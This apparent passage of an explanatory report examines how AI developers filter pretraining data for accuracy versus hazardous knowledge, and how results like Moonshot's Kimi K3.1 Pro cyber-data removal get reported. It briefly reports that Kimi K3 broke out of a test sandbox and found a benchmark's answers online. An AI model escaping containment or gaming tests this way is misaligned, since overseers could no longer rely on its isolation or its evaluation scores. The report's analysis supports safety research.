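The accuracy-filtered model rejects 15 points more of the common false claims than the unfiltered model, which supports the claim that the accuracy filter worked. It gains only three points on ordinary questions, so testing with those alone would have understated the benefit. As a side effect, hazardous knowledge also rose by four points.

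The hazard filter lowered the model's score for hazardous knowledge from 50 to 28 and its score in neighboring biology by four points. The 22-point drop overstates the protection because an attacker can retrain either model. After the same retraining, the filtered model scored 45 and the unfiltered model 56, a gap of 11 points. Comparing the retrained filtered model with the unfiltered model before retraining (50) would understate the protection, because only the filtered model would have had the attacker's extra training.

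Suppose the developer had trained only the unfiltered model and the one with both filters. Rejection of false claims rises from 60 to 70 and hazardous knowledge falls from 50 to 29, so the two filters together had the intended effects. But the developer couldn't tell that adding the hazard filter lowered the first score by five points without also training a model with only the accuracy filter, which scores 75.

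The four models together also show whether the filters interfere with each other. The accuracy filter added 15 points by itself and 13 when the hazard filter was also in use:

$$(70 - 57) - (75 - 60) = -2$$

An interaction this small is hard to detect. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the standard error of this difference is about three points, and reducing it to one point would take nearly 9,000 questions. Giving all four models the same questions helps, but researchers would still need to repeat the training runs, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting points also differ a little.

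The table doesn't show that the accuracy filter worked by removing false text. The filter might have removed more gossip than chemistry and improved the model by changing the mix of subjects. To check this, the developer would need a fifth model, trained after randomly deleting as many documents on each subject as the filter removed. If that model did as well as the accuracy-filtered one, the filter's judgments about truth didn't contribute to the improvement.

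No published experiment appears to have trained all four models, though the cost would be modest by the field's standards. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU hours to train each of their models. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume in their study of protein models, training four such models would cost about $250,000, roughly an eighth as much as the laboratory trial.

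## How does success at one get reported as success at the other?

Developers rarely publish comparisons like these. A model release usually describes data filtering in a sentence or two, which may cover several purposes. The model card (a short technical description) for Gemma 3, an open-weight model that Google released in 2025, has separate entries for child sexual abuse material and personal data, and one for filtering based on "content quality and safety". That entry is evidence that Google filtered for both quality and safety, but "safety" could mean removing pornography, insults or weapons knowledge.

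Such wording lets readers credit one kind of filter with the other's success, without being false. There appears to be no clear documented case of a developer citing better accuracy as proof that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, or citing the lack of such knowledge as proof of accuracy. The nearest examples are true results that readers could easily overinterpret.

### What developers disclose

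Developers still seldom say exactly what they remove, but some name the hazard. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, describes removing harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters first built for GPT-4o. It doesn't give the share of documents removed.

Anthropic's post on the experiment by Chen and colleagues describes removing "potentially harmful information." By itself, that phrase could include a false cancer cure. The post clarifies it by specifying the risk that people with basic technical backgrounds could develop weapons of mass destruction. It also gives the method and results, far more than a model card does. But the experiment used one medium-sized model, so the post doesn't establish what Anthropic removed from the training data of the Claude models it sells.

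The industry does have terms that cover only the filtering of hazardous knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, classes data filtering as "capability limitation", meaning measures to keep a model from having knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) also counts pretraining filtering as one of five safeguards against misuse, alongside later training, monitoring, access control and tests before release.

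In these reports, "data filtering" doesn't include quality filters, which remove far more text. A developer that reports having "filtered its training data" could mean either kind of filtering.

### A model with its hacking skills cut

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot kept the general coding material. It released the model's parameters in early November, so anyone can now download the model (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

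Moonshot also trained a version without these removals and compared the two. In the test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. Constantin (2026) gives the scores for both versions and for two other open-weight models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

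| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The same results can be described in very different ways. The removals lowered the success rate by about a tenth and doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They also prevented only a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solves 2.4 times as many tasks as K3.

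An attacker who can keep trying would notice even less difference. If every task were equally hard and a single attempt succeeded with probability $p$, the share of tasks solved in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

The two scores then correspond to $p = 0.54$ without the removals and $p = 0.43$ with them. At $p = 0.43$, the released model would solve 89% of tasks in four attempts and 94% in five, so one or two more attempts would make up for the filter. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can't solve, so this calculation probably understates the filter's effect somewhat.

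The effect may be small partly because the filtering started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Maier says the removals happened during reinforcement learning and mid-training (another name for the annealing stage that O'Brien and colleagues filtered). The effect may also be small because hacking is closely tied to ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

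Both news headlines describe Moonshot as having cut or curbed the model's hacking ability. That ability is lower than in a version Moonshot never released, but more than double that of the model people could already download. Both articles mention that the new model beats its predecessor, but someone who read only the headline would probably conclude that it was less dangerous.

Moonshot's stated aim was narrower. It told the press it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, the model scored above DeepSeek's before the removals and below it afterward, and Moonshot says the best closed models remain ahead. A filter can meet that aim even if the model still solves four out of five exploit tasks.

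O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, has become more worried about how others use results like these. On the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) wrote that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". The paper emphasized what filtering can prevent a model from learning, when it should have emphasized that an attacker can retrain the model or put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien also regrets arguing in 2025 that a model with a search tool adds little to what its user could find alone. By late 2026, O'Brien was getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate experiments, despite already knowing how to code.

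One participant asked which companies were treating filtering this way, having seen little publicity about filtering from open-weight developers. Another thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", because its results seemed weak and the headlines left that out. The accusation seems too harsh, since Moonshot gave the figures that make its result look modest, and few developers have published any comparison of this kind.

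### Better scores presented as safety

Ren and colleagues gave the word "safetywashing" a more exact meaning in a 2024 paper of that name, which uses it for presenting general improvements in capability as progress in safety. They collected many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score for each model. If $b_{ij}$ is the standardized score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, its capability score is

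$$c_i = \sum_j w_j \, b_{ij}$$

with the weights $w_j$ chosen so that $c_i$ captures as much as possible of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed $c_i$.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correlated closely with general capability. A higher score may therefore reflect a better model overall, with no contribution from any safety measure. On WMDP, more capable models scored worse for safety because they know more of the hazardous material, so developers can't easily use it to pass off general progress as safety.

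A quality filter could raise both a model's TruthfulQA score and its hazardous knowledge. A developer that listed TruthfulQA under "safety" and left out WMDP would report only the improvement, even if every number it published were correct.

A truthfulness test can be useful despite a strong correlation, because patients benefit from a model that gives fewer false answers, whatever the reason for the improvement. But it is a mistake to credit a filter with the improvement, or to assume that the improvement extends to weapons.

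On Moonshot's test of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% in Kimi K3's answers to 8.3% in K3.1 Pro's. The two models differ in all of K3.1 Pro's additional training, and Maier points out that Moonshot released too little information to attribute the gains to anything more specific than more and better reinforcement learning. The share of false claims can also fall because a model makes fewer claims, as happened when researchers fine-tuned models to write biographies.

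The figure for false claims compares the new model with its predecessor, while the headline figure for hacking compares it with an unreleased version of itself. Compared with K3 on both measures, the new model makes far fewer false claims and is much better at hacking. We would expect a more capable model to be both more accurate and more dangerous.

### Offensive language and dangerous knowledge

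Filters described as removing "harmful" content often look for offensive language. *Position*, the paper on alignment methods as a censor's toolkit, describes a simple method that counts "dirty words" to catch adult websites missing from a blocklist. A technical paper on a dangerous pathogen would contain none of these words, while a page where survivors describe their abuse might contain several.

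*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to identify the filters developers use to reduce harm, then tested how these filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made the groups they should protect from abuse more underrepresented in the training data.

These filters can even increase a model's exposure to weapons knowledge. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tested left 61% of one dataset. Suppose none of the hazardous documents used offensive language, so that all of them passed. Their concentration would then rise by a factor of

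$$\frac{1}{0.61} \approx 1.64$$

With a fixed number of training tokens, a model would be trained on 64% more hazardous text than if the developer had used no filter. Yet the developer could truthfully say that it had removed 39% of its data as harmful, and many readers would take this for an unusually strict safeguard against misuse.

The announcement would also hide who is harmed by mistakes. A bad toxicity filter mostly removes the speech of people who use or quote offensive words, while a bad hazard filter mostly removes science. A single figure for "harmful content removed" doesn't show how much of each was lost.

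### A model that knows less isn't more trustworthy

A successful hazard filter leaves a model ignorant of a subject, and that ignorance is easy to mistake for good behavior. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had broken out of a test sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and found a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking material from later training might make such an escape less likely to succeed, but it gives little reason to think the model would be less likely to attempt one.

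A model's honesty with its users is also a matter of propensity, which O'Brien and colleagues doubt filtering can control. The WMDP score contains no information about honesty.

In an October 2026 hearing, the British member of parliament Sarah Edwards questioned why models need to train on "everything in the world". She suggested that public-sector models built for specific tasks would be easier to contain in "what they do and how they do it". Narrow training can limit what a model can do, but its behavior within those limits needs separate testing, because a model for a benefits office could lack knowledge of virology and still mislead claimants.

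Claims that filtering has no side effects need similar care. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, but they warn that removing so much data may unpredictably change the model's behavior in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover. Rathi and Radford's filtered models changed in this way when they gave false health answers, although those models had lost a whole field of medicine.

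### Censorship described as cleaning

A developer can also remove true statements because they are unwelcome and call the result cleaner data. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article on how Chinese developers censor their models. They start by filtering out "problematic" information and building a list of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has created a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. A developer could use the same words, "problematic" and "safe", to describe filtering out weapons information or spam.

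This censorship can affect developers who never chose it. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even Western models give censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the government has heavily influenced the available text in that language. Readers can't learn about this gap in the data from a developer's description of its filters, since the documents were missing before the developer collected anything. An accuracy filter might widen the gap if it checked claims against sources that mostly repeat the official account.

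Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the risk. On this view, governments that want to censor AI have simpler tools, such as banning foreign models, and constitutions and courts restrain governments in liberal democracies. The paper's own comparison of methods partly supports the objection, because a censor in a hurry would choose to give a finished model a hidden instruction rather than filter its pretraining data. The instruction takes almost no resources and works immediately, whereas filtering takes very large amounts of computing and access to the whole training process.

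They answer that legal protection depends on a state willing and able to enforce it, and that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect a company that manipulates its own model. Users may also be able to trick a model into ignoring a hidden instruction, but this doesn't help them recover facts that a filter removed before training.

None of this makes a weapons filter objectionable censorship. Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for methods that violate internationally recognized human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have "no visibility into, or recourse against" those actors' decisions. A filter for weapons knowledge serves nearly everyone, but if the developer keeps its scope secret, users have to trust that it covers only weapons.

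Reporting each purpose separately would make censorship harder to disguise. If a developer removes a true account of a massacre as "low-quality" text, the label is too vague to refute. With separate reports, the developer would have to either list the account under its accuracy filter and claim that the massacre didn't happen, or list it under its hazard filter and explain how knowing about the massacre helps someone cause mass harm. The developer could still lie, but outsiders could check the lie against the historical record.

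Ball and Hackemann want independent auditors to have access to developers' data and methods. For developers who won't cooperate, they propose standard tests that outsiders can run to measure which information a model suppresses. Current tests cover only narrow areas, such as Chinese censorship or historical figures.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, published in July 2025, developers describe where the data came from and what they did to remove illegal content. But most hazardous knowledge, including nearly all published virology, is legal, and so are most false claims about medicine. A developer could therefore complete the template without mentioning an accuracy filter or a hazard filter.

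A voluntary code of practice from the same month goes further. Its documentation form has one entry for how the developer processed its data, such as by removing advertisements, and another for how it detected unsuitable sources, such as illegal material. Developers give this form to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists "filtering and cleaning training data" as an example of a measure against severe risks, and developers must describe their measures to the EU's AI Office. A hazard filter would belong in that description, but the public may see no more than a summary.

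The EU's documents separate illegal content from ordinary processing, but they don't require developers to report the removal of false claims separately from that of dangerous true ones. Adding this requirement would create little extra work, since a developer that runs both filters already has separate counts of what each removed. Measuring each filter's effect would be harder because it takes extra training runs.

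### A disclosure that keeps the purposes apart

A useful disclosure would include each filter's purpose, how much data it removed, and its effect compared with a model that differs only in that filter. It would also include each filter's effect on the test meant for the other filter. It could describe hazardous subjects by category without publishing the documents or a list of the most dangerous terms. The example below covers the model with both filters from the previous section's invented results, and the additional figures are also invented.

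> To improve performance, we removed 90% of our web text with a classifier that favors educational writing. We did not check whether the text we kept is true. To reduce false answers, we removed 0.5% of the remaining documents because they repeat medical claims that our reviewers found to be false. The model rejects 70% of common false claims, compared with 57% for a model trained without this step. Removing the false claims also raised its score for hazardous knowledge from 28% to 29%. To limit misuse, we removed 1% of the remaining documents for their subject, whether or not they were accurate. An appendix lists the subjects by category. Specialists read a random sample of these removed documents and judged that 40% were on the listed subjects. Removing documents by subject lowered the model's score for hazardous knowledge from 54% to 29%, where guessing would give 25%. After $10,000 worth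 of retraining, the score was 47%, compared with 58% for a model trained without this step. The model can still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. Removing documents by subject also lowered its score in neighboring biology from 67% to 63%, and its rejection of common false claims from 75% to 70%. We removed another 2% of documents for offensive language, but we have no evidence that this limits misuse. We did not select any documents for removal because of their political views, and an outside auditor has our keyword lists and the examples on which we trained our classifiers.
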